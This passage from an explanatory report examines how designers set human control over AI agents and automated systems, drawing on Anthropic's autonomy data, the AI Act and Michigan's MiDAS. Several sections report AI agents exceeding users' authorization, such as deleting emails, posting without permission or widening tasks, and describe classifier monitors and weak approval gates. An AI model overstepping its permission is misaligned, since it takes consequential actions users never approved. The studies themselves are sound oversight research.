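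Feng and colleagues make better use of the distinction when they criticize AI companies' safety policies. Some of these policies treat the ability to do certain tasks autonomously, such as earning money, as a threshold for greater risk. But an agent that needs one click from its user to earn money may be about as risky as one that needs none.

### The settings

Developers implement a level of control through a few ordinary settings. The table gives examples from the lending program and the coding agent.

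| Setting | More human control | Less human control |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The agent stops before every command | It stops only before payments, or never |
| Default | New users approve each action until they change the setting | The agent runs freely until they change it |
| Time limit on a veto | A refusal waits two days for objections | It waits ten minutes |
| Scope of permissions | The agent can read the customer database | It can also delete records |
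| Fallback | A blocked agent stops and hands over to a named employee | It looks for another route by itself |
| Stop switch | The person watching can halt all activity at once | They have to find an engineer who can |

The effect of each setting depends on the others. A ten-minute veto window may be long enough if the agent isn't permitted to do anything irreversible, and narrow permissions can also make a weak gate tolerable. Even a two-day window is useless if nobody is notified. A stop switch works only if someone is watching and recognizes trouble, so a designer who relies on one also has to provide a readable log.

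When designers choose a default, they choose for everyone who never opens the settings menu, and they shape what new users regard as normal.

### What users do with the settings

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use some of these settings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used data from Claude Code, its programming agent, where it could follow whole sessions. The company also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) by agents that other businesses had built on its models. Privacy constraints kept its researchers from inspecting the data directly, so they used Claude to classify it.

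At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could switch to full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20 per cent of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.) Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving actions one by one to watching and stepping in when necessary.

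That is plausible, but the figures cannot prove it. Users who approve every command have little reason to interrupt, so interruptions could rise once they stop doing so, even if they pay no more attention than before. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32 per cent of interruptions to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who reached 750 sessions within a few months were also unusually heavy users, and may have been more willing than most to trust the agent from the start.

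Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn duration rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic infers that capability was not the only cause, because the increase was smooth rather than jumping with each new model release. This gives Feng and colleagues some support, because it suggests that people gradually let similar models run for longer. But users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out the effect of capability.

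Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled from August to December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People have an obvious reason to intervene less when an agent is more reliable, so it is hard to separate a change in human control from a change in reliability.

Among the sampled tool calls, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex goals (67 per cent) than for the simplest ones (87 per cent). Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of steps, so the tasks where errors are hardest to spot may also have the least supervision.

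Anthropic treats these human-involvement figures as upper bounds, because in its checks Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. The figures may also miss some human involvement, since the company could not see whether its customers reviewed the results later. The sample gives extra weight to agents that make many tool calls, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can test a result before using it. All the data concern one company's models. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of Claude Code users doubled, so a straight-line projection of the earlier trend would be unreliable.

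#### Newer figures and a new default

Six months later, in August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, a separate program called a classifier, instead of the user, reviews each action and judges whether it is safe or risky. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code falls back to asking the user. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

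By then many users had already given up reviewing. They approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

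The company was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own code at stake, so the result probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own projects. The decline within sessions is more informative because it suggests that a designer can weaken an approval gate by adding more gates. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Plans contain more to disagree with than routine commands do, but a designer who wants a person's judgment would still do well to ask for it on decisions that a person might reasonably dispute.

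#### Maker, user or model

Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together shape how autonomously an agent works. The model affects this by stopping to ask questions, which Claude Code did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users affect it by turning off approvals or interrupting. The product's designers decide which of these options exist and which is the default.

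The three contributions are not equally independent, however. Claude asks questions partly because the company trains it to, so much of the model's contribution comes from the company. The company also sets the defaults. In August 2026 it moved subscribers on most individual and team plans from reviewing actions to automatic review if they had never chosen a setting, while enterprise customers still had to opt in. Users can switch back at any time, but they can choose only from the options the company provides. Employers also have some control, since an administrator can set the default for a whole organization or turn auto mode off.

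A system's autonomy is always somebody's choice, but developers don't make that choice alone. The company that builds the model, the business that builds a product on it, the employer and the user each help decide how much autonomy the system has, and none of them necessarily knows everything the others have decided.

### More automation without less control

Feng and colleagues put their five roles on a single line, as Sheridan and Verplank did with their ten levels. Shneiderman objects that a single line forces designers to choose between automation and human control when they could have much of both, and he proposes treating the two as separate dimensions. For example, a phone camera sets the aperture, corrects for shaking hands and adjusts to the light, but the photographer previews the picture, frames it, picks the focus point and decides when to shoot. A lift coordinates with other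 lifts and keeps its doors shut between floors, while the passenger chooses the floor.

Not every system should combine high human control with high automation. An airbag or a pacemaker has to act before anyone could intervene, and Shneiderman accepts full computer control there. People who ride a bicycle or play the piano want to do it themselves. He also describes dangers at both extremes. Boeing left an automatic system out of the 737 MAX manual and did not train pilots to override it. At the other extreme, a driver with full control can start a car while drunk unless a breath-test lock prevents it.

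Shneiderman's most detailed example is a pump that gives patients pain relief after surgery. A simple drip delivers a fixed amount, and a more automated pump chooses doses from sensor readings, but the patient can control neither. A third design has a trigger that the patient squeezes for more, with a lockout to prevent an overdose. In the version he prefers, the patient still squeezes the trigger, but the machine calculates a suitable dose from data about the patient and the disease, and a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps.

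The preferred pump combines a good deal of automation with a good deal of patient control, but it sets the size of the dose, whereas with the simpler trigger patients influence both how much they receive and when. Similarly, the camera's owner normally leaves the aperture to the software. More automation need not reduce a person's control over a whole task, because the machine can take over the means while the person keeps control of the aims. But either the person or the machine makes each individual decision, and the best a designer can do is let the person overrule the machine. The objection is therefore a reason not to use one number for a whole system, but the trade-off between automation and control remains within each decision.

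*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two meanings of "autonomy": self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA did not fully use the abilities of its early Mars rovers because the consequences of an error would have been so serious. Instead, a large team of engineers directed the rovers closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and they call the opposite mistake, giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, "over-trust". The rovers are also a good example for Feng and colleagues, since NASA kept the machines' autonomy below their capability.

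According to Bradshaw and colleagues, balancing the two is not enough, because a capable machine can still be impossible to work with if nobody understands what it is doing. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) develops this idea into a method for designing robots that work with people. The method begins with how the person and the machine depend on each other, whereas traditional design divides a job into tasks and assigns each to one or the other. Some dependencies are "hard", meaning the work cannot go ahead without them, while "soft" ones offer a chance to do it better.

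Johnson and colleagues use the example of a blind person with a guide dog to show how dependencies multiply. The person cannot see the way, so the dog leads. But the dog does not know where the person wants to go, so the person now needs a way to direct it. Handing over one function can create a need for control somewhere else. They therefore ask designers to give each partner enough observability (it can tell what the other is doing), predictability (it can tell what the other will do next) and directability (it can influence the other).

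These requirements explain why some highly automated systems feel controllable and others don't. A programmer who lets an agent work for an hour can still control the result if they can read its plan, see a running list of its changes and easily interrupt it with new instructions. Feng's observer has the log but can direct the agent only by ending its work.

### When an agent exceeds its permission

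Another objection is that a designer's choice may not take effect. For example, a user may ask an agent only to suggest which emails to delete, and find that it has deleted some.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a benchmark to test whether agents exceed their users' authorization. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions and developed 286 tasks from them. Each task specifies the user's request, what would count as completing it and which actions would go too far. In one task, an agent may consult a programming forum about an error but may not post there from the user's account. The agents exceeded the user's authorization in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs with four models. More reasoning before acting made almost no difference overall.

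One in five is not the rate to expect in everyday use, because the tasks come from cases in which an agent had already misbehaved, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible. The benchmark does show that a written instruction leaves much of the outcome to the model. Agents overstepped less often in runs where they consulted the user before finishing (14.0 per cent, against 21.6 per cent in other runs). Zhang and colleagues did not make some agents consult the user, so this is only a correlation, but it held for every model and software framework tested.

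Users report similar behaviour outside the laboratory. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent departing from what its user expected. Many users complained that an agent had widened the task or taken a consequential step without asking. One user wanted only recommendations but found the agent rewriting the text. People post about unusual or annoying experiences, so these counts cannot show how common the problem is. In a follow-up study, 73 experienced users tended to rate the failures they considered most serious as the hardest to notice, which is a concern for anyone who relies on users to step in when something goes wrong.

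An agent sometimes oversteps with the user's consent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails and travel. The assistant attempted seven actions that nobody had requested. One group approved or refused every action. Another first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

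The people who wrote rules blocked about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60 per cent in the group that decided each one. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. "Overreach" is a somewhat harsh word for some of these actions, because all 31 people who faced a request to telephone the airport and confirm the flight agreed to it, and may well have been glad of the call. Even so, Yan's results suggest that giving people more settings does not by itself give them more control.

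Designers can reply that an instruction in a prompt is a weak setting, because "ask before deleting" works only if the model complies. An agent without access to the delete function cannot delete anything. Feng's claim is therefore strongest for limits that other software enforces, and weakest for limits that are only requests to the model. Software enforcement can fail too. In a technical test, Yan used a language model to match tools to the users' categories, and it failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that a "never" rule should have covered. Permissions are also often too broad. An agent that needs to delete temporary files can usually delete other files in the same folder, and only its understanding of the request keeps it from doing so.

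### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness and filtering job applications. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy. The provider builds them into the system or specifies them for the organization that will use it.

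The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must remain aware of automation bias and be able to disregard or reverse an output, or halt the system with a stop button or similar control. Much of this resembles what Johnson and colleagues call observability and directability. A separate article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

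Article 14 contains no general requirement for an approval gate. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 would otherwise allow a bank to let its program send refusals without a signature, provided that an employee could effectively oversee the program and intervene. Because the article requires only that oversight be possible, a provider could comply by supplying a well-designed screen, even if a hurried officer barely looks at it.

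The Act applies in stages, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. The timetable in the original 2024 text may therefore be wrong about when a particular provider must comply.

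## Why designers reduce human control

The AI Act leaves a bank largely free to decide how much time its officers spend on a lending program, and a bank that wants them to spend less can give respectable reasons. Some systems have to act faster than a person can, and others work where people can't go. A program may treat similar cases more consistently than a tired officer, or make fewer mistakes. An officer's attention also costs money. Each reason holds only under certain conditions, and it is easy to cite one when those conditions aren't met.

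### Speed and distance

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) sorts failures by how much time they leave for a response. If a plant can run safely for several minutes while the operator works out what has happened, the operator can shut it down by hand. Some failures in a pressurized water reactor develop within seconds and without warning, so even close monitoring would give the operator no useful information about them. These failures require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. For failures of intermediate speed, operators can "buy time" with a drilled reaction, which takes frequent practice on a realistic simulator.

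In a reactor, physical processes determine how quickly the system must respond, but in many other systems the designer chooses the deadline. If a bank's program produces refusals faster than officers can read them, the bank could hold the letters until morning, since no applicant needs a refusal within a second. Speed is a good reason to leave people out only if waiting does harm and the automatic response is reliable enough to work alone.

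Keeping people away from danger often doesn't require reducing their control, because they can operate a robot from somewhere safer. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) accepts that robots may save people from injury by defusing bombs, removing poisons or working in dangerous factories. But a technician can steer a bomb-disposal robot from behind a wall, as MIT's operators controlled their mechanical arm from a distance.

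Autonomy becomes necessary when the link to the machine is slow or missing and the machine cannot wait. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars. Engineers could still direct NASA's early rovers from Earth, because a parked rover is at little risk while it waits for instructions. A spacecraft landing on Mars cannot pause its descent to wait for them, so it has to land by itself.

### Consistency

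One reason to reduce human control is consistency. A scoring program with fixed weights gives the same loan application the same score every time, while ten loan officers probably would not. Mitchell and colleagues mention mood, hunger, lack of sleep and biased perceptions of people as causes of human inconsistency, and suggest that software might do better in customer support.

They also doubt that current agents are consistent. They knew of no rigorous research on agents' consistency, and the language models inside many agents can answer similar questions differently. This variation can compound when an agent takes many steps. Consistency is therefore a much stronger argument for using a traditional credit score than for using an agent that reads the file and writes its own assessment.

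*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, notes that a model can also lose accuracy as the patients change, even though it still returns the same output for the same input. One sepsis model already in use at hospitals scored only 0.63 in an outside test, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Consistency is valuable when the rule is right and the cases differ only in ways that the program records. Otherwise, the program repeats the same mistake in every case. Officers who decide inconsistently make different mistakes, so an applicant rejected by one may get a better hearing from another.

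### The cost of attention

Organizations still devote a lot of human attention to AI, which costs money. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems. Of these, 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and about 74 per cent relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

A simple rule can show when reviewing a system's decisions is worth the cost. It is only an illustration with invented figures, not a result from the literature. Suppose the bank's program decides on small loans and an officer could review each decision. Review pays if

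e·d·L > c + (1 − e)·f·M

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Share of the program's decisions that are wrong | 2% |
| d | Share of those errors that the officer catches | 60% |
| L | The bank's loss from each error | $500 |
| c | Cost of the officer's time per decision | $4 |
| f | Share of correct decisions that the officer wrongly overturns | 1% |
| M | Loss from each wrongly overturned decision | $100 |

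The left side is the average loss the officer prevents per decision, 0.02 × 0.60 × $500 = $6.00. The right side is the cost of the officer's time plus the average loss the officer causes, $4 + 0.98 × 0.01 × $100 = $4.98. Review therefore saves about a dollar per decision.

Now suppose that engineers halve the program's error rate to 1 per cent. The officer works just as well as before but now prevents only $3.00 of losses per decision and costs $4.99, so the bank saves almost $2 per decision by dropping the review. With these figures, review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 1.66 per cent.

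The bank counts only its own losses. If each error also costs outsiders $1,000, perhaps because a wrongly refused applicant loses a flat, the same review at an error rate of 1 per cent is worth 0.01 × 0.60 × $1,500 = $9.00 to society. The bank still drops the review, although it costs only $4.99. Counting everyone's losses, review would pay until the error rate fell to about 0.55 per cent. Between 0.55 and 1.66 per cent, the bank gains by dropping a review that is worth more to society than it costs. A law that made the bank compensate wrongly refused applicants would narrow this gap by adding their losses to L.

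Whether review pays for itself depends heavily on the officer's performance. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the officer must catch at least half of the errors. An officer who caught only 13.6 per cent, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, would save the bank $1.36 for every $4.98 it spent on review. Review also loses money if the officer catches 60 per cent of errors but overturns more than about 2 per cent of correct decisions.

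#### Where to look, and for how long

The rule treats all decisions alike, but a sensible bank would not. Suppose the average error rate is 1 per cent, but the program errs in 5.5 per cent of one tenth of its cases, such as those of self-employed applicants, and in only 0.5 per cent of the rest. Reviewing every file would cost more than it saved, but reviewing only the risky tenth would prevent an average of $16.50 in losses per file at a cost of less than $5.

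This works only if the bank can tell which cases are risky. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also gives results from READY, a method for measuring how much oversight a system needs. Two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone, but to reach the same target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the cases for one and 29.6 per cent for the other. One plausible reason is that errors take less reviewing to catch when they occur in cases a reviewer knows to be doubtful.

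Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, makes the length of each check a choice as well. In this model the chance of finding an error grows with every minute of checking, but more and more slowly. The best checking time is

minutes = k × ln(error rate ÷ threshold)

where k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The threshold is k divided by the difference between the cost of an error that escapes and the cost of repairing one in time. If k is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 and an escaped error costs 600, the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85 per cent. A worker should then spend about 12 minutes on a draft from a system that errs 10 per cent of the time, about 4 minutes if it errs 2 per cent of the time, and none at all below the threshold.

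In both of the first two cases, 0.85 per cent of drafts still go out with an error. The better system saves the worker time but does not make the work more accurate until the worker stops checking altogether. Misplaced trust does more harm. A worker who mistakes a 10 per cent error rate for 1 per cent saves about 12 minutes per draft but causes a net loss of 33.5 minutes, because others have to deal with the extra errors.

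Lijo tested part of this with AI reviewers, which checked drafts containing nine figures against company filings. When Lijo told them that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, they checked seven fewer figures than when they knew the true rate, and they let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of the drafts, compared with none. This is not direct evidence about people, who may check less or more than the one model tested.

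A firm also has to review decisions to learn the error rate before it can safely drop review. By the statistics Lijo uses, the bank would need about 180 audited decisions in a row without an error to be 95 per cent confident that its program's error rate was below 1.66 per cent. It would have to repeat the audit whenever the program or the applicants changed much.

### When a better system makes the reviewer worse

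The review rule treats the officer's catch rate as fixed. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) drop that assumption in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their economic model, a firm gives the final decision either to an employee or to an AI. The employee chooses how hard to investigate, but has somewhat different preferences from the firm's. For instance, a lorry driver may prefer a route that passes a friend's town. The AI has no such preferences, but it finds the firm's best option only some of the time.

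The employee investigates less when the AI has authority, because the AI will often make the decision anyway. The employee also investigates less as the AI improves, even while holding the final decision, because the AI's recommendation is an acceptable fallback. Athey and colleagues describe this as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the firm earns 100 from its own favourite option, 80 from the employee's favourite and nothing if neither the employee nor the AI finds a good one. The employee values the firm's favourite half as much as their own, and the cost of investigating rises with the square of the effort. The model then gives these results:

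| AI finds the best option | Employee decides: chance that they investigate successfully | Firm earns | AI decides: chance that the employee investigates successfully | Firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no AI) | 100% | 80.0 | n/a | n/a |
| 60% of the time | 70% | 74.0 | 40% | 72.8 |
| 90% of the time | 55% | 84.5 | 10% | 90.8 |

If the firm uses the mediocre AI, it should leave the employee in charge, though it would do better still with no AI at all. If it uses the good one, it should let the AI decide, even though the employee then contributes almost nothing. A designer can therefore have a sound reason for reducing human control that has little to do with saving a salary. A person who has stopped trying adds little, and leaving them in charge means giving up some of the AI's better choices.

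The model also implies that a firm that wants to keep its employee alert may prefer an AI that is less reliable than it could be, or one biased towards options the employee dislikes. Athey and colleagues call the second kind "antagonistic AI". A bank seems unlikely to ask for either, and the model leaves out much of what makes people careful, including pride in their work and fear of blame. But it explains why improving a system can disappoint a firm that expected its reviewers to stay as careful as before.

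### How many errors people catch

Bainbridge drew on psychology to raise a similar worry. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate what they can and leave operators the remaining tasks, usually watching for rare emergencies and handling them. Laboratory studies from around 1950 had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

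A further difficulty is that managers install a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. The operator can judge at most whether a result looks acceptable. (The effect of long monitoring on professional skill is a separate matter, which comes up with the licensed professions.)

This suggests that, under the review rule, officers may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. An officer who catches 60 per cent of errors when they appear in 2 per cent of files may catch less than 60 per cent when they appear in 0.2 per cent. The half-hour limit does not carry over directly, because having to open each loan file is not quite the same as watching a dial.

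#### Automation bias

Experiments on automation bias show very different rates among different reviewers. *What is Human in Judgment?*, a 2026 comparison of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy, measured how often people abandoned their own answer for incorrect AI advice. The rate was 9.0 per cent for the public and 3.9 per cent for the cadets. These figures exclude problems that people missed because the AI did not flag them.

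The effort required to correct a system also affects whether people do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Loan officers who face extra paperwork for disagreeing with a score may also be less likely to correct a wrong one.

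Some laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine studies paid online workers to make judgements they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. The studies that did find it among such experts had much weaker evidence for it.

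However, expertise does not fully protect users. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, erroneous AI advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. The evidence of such harm in medicine comes mostly from small or single studies, so the size of the effect in an ordinary clinic is uncertain.

#### Combinations of people and AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

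The average hides a sharp division. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI alone was better, adding a person made the result worse. Two tasks from experiments by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate this, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
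| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

These figures limit what the catch rate and the rate of false alarms could have been. Out of 100 hotel reviews, the AI got 27 wrong. If people corrected 9 of those, they must also have changed 13 of its 73 correct answers to wrong ones to end up with 69 correct. With the birds, even if they never changed a correct answer, they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, or 63 per cent. A reviewer who cannot do the task well is also likely to judge poorly when to overrule the machine. As a system improves, review becomes less useful because there are fewer errors to catch and the reviewer may be less able to recognize them.

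Those experiments mostly predate today's AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract data, and found much the same pattern in 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested AI alone, combinations performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests that an officer might contribute more by telephoning the applicant than by approving the score. That finding is exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

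Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people no chance to improve. Only 10 of its 74 studies gave participants in any condition feedback on whether their answers were right. When people received both feedback and an explanation of the AI's output, the human–AI combination tended to outperform the better of the two working alone by 0.30 standard deviations, although the uncertainty interval included zero. With explanations but no feedback, the combination fell short by 0.31.

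No study varied the feedback experimentally, so this is a correlation. It is still a reasonable objection to treating the averages as universal. It offers less reassurance about lending, where a loan officer may wait two years to learn whether a borrower repaid and seldom learns anything about the applicants they refused.

### Radiologists and the saving of attention

A Swedish trial of breast screening tested a way to reduce radiologists' workload while still having a person read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the standard reading by two radiologists or an AI-supported reading. The AI sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

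Screening with the AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard reading. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer were correctly given the all-clear. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light in the AI group, against 1.76 in the standard group. That difference could easily be chance, but the result was enough to show that the new method was not appreciably worse on this measure. Sánchez reports that the reading workload fell by 44 per cent, and notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of harmless tumours.

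In terms of the review rule, the hospitals reduced the work of review while catching more cancers and raising no more false alarms. The result is also a reason to be less pessimistic about vigilance, because the radiologists found most of the cancers even though cancer turned up in only five or six women per thousand.

The trial doesn't support removing the radiologist, because a person read every mammogram. The AI both sorted and marked the images, so the trial can't show whether the sorting or the marking helped more.

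### Human error and the driverless car

Human error justifies removing people only if the machine does better than the people it replaces. The machine should also do better alone than under human supervision, at least once the supervisor's cost is included. Driverless taxis now provide good evidence on the first point.

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It estimates that over that distance its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo has a commercial interest in this result, but it publishes its data and method. The human figures come from police reports and exclude freeways. Waymo raised the figures for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 per cent that go unreported. The reduction in injury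 crashes ranged from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco.

An outside study reached a similar conclusion, with smaller numbers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by motor insurers. According to the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. The institute also wants better federal crash data. Lewinsky, in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, adds that the study covered 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, that injury crashes were 81 per cent lower, and that Austin was an exception to the overall result.

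This record is limited mainly by where the cars drove. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars in the data drove only on urban roads the company had mapped beforehand. The record also compares the cars with human drivers in general, some of whom are drunk, sleepy or looking at a phone, so a sober professional taxi driver would be harder to beat.

Neither study compares a driverless taxi with the same taxi and an attentive person behind the wheel, so the second point remains open, but cost probably decides whether to keep the driver anyway. If a safety driver costs $30 an hour and the taxi averages 15 miles an hour, the driver costs $2 a mile, or $2 million over a million miles. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes over that distance, so even a driver who prevented all of them would cost about $3 million per crash avoided, though the driver might also stop the car from blocking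 a fire engine.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. Northern Express describes one claimant whose part-time job paid every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. The figures didn't match, and the system classified her case as fraud without human review. She needed a year and a half to clear her name.

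The system's most often quoted error rate, 93 per cent, comes from the first official review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. Michigan Building Trades (2017) reports that 20,965 of 22,427 findings in that review were wrong. The final review was larger and produced a lower rate. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency reversed 85 per cent of 40,195 findings that the computer had made by itself and 44 per cent of another 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator.

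In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that claimants had still been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. The distinction mattered a great deal to them because Michigan's penalties for unemployment fraud were the highest in the country, according to the official in charge (Associated Press, 2017).

#### How much the investigators helped

The difference between 85 and 44 per cent suggests that investigators prevented many false accusations. However, the agency did not divide the cases at random, and those referred to an investigator may have been different from the start.

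The review covered only people who received a penalty, so it omits anyone an investigator cleared. If the two groups had been alike, the investigators would therefore have done better than the figures seem to show. Suppose 85 of 100 accusations are false, and investigators dismiss only false ones. If 44 per cent of the remaining accusations are false, then about 12 false accusations remain beside the 15 true ones, and the investigators have caught 73 of the 85, or 86 per cent. The real figure could be far lower, because the two groups may well have differed.

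Investigators also missed errors. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, gives a reversal rate of 47.5 per cent at that stage. In 72 per cent of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have earned money in March. The federal Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

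An investigator who accepted this method would have confirmed the finding even after reading the file carefully. Removing the person made matters worse in Michigan, but a bad rule caused much of the damage, even when people were involved. In another 15 per cent of the reversals, staff learned something new by contacting the claimant, and a conversation can prevent this kind of error. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says that from August 2015, trained staff decided every fraud case and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information.

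#### Who bore the losses

Under the review rule, errors this common would justify human review at almost any wage, provided that the agency counted the claimants' losses. But the agency could gain money from a false finding, at least until it had to refund more than $20.8 million. SBAM, a Michigan small-business association, reports that the agency's fund of penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, a rise that critics connected with MiDAS.

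This does not prove that officials removed the investigators to collect penalties, because the agency was also short of staff time. A September 2014 consultant's report, cited by Government Technology, found that old cases took up a third of the agency's workload. But the agency had little financial reason to notice that the system was failing.

Neither Waymo's cars nor Michigan's system relied on a human decision-maker, but Waymo learns of its error when a car crashes. The crash is visible at once, federal rules require the company to report it, and an injured person can sue. Michigan's claimants had to discover a notice, understand it and appeal, often without knowing what the computer had found, so a false accusation could go undetected for years.

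### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face think developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They rank agents by how much the AI model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At successively higher levels, it chooses between paths, then picks tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. They call an agent fully autonomous only at the highest level, where the model writes and runs new code.

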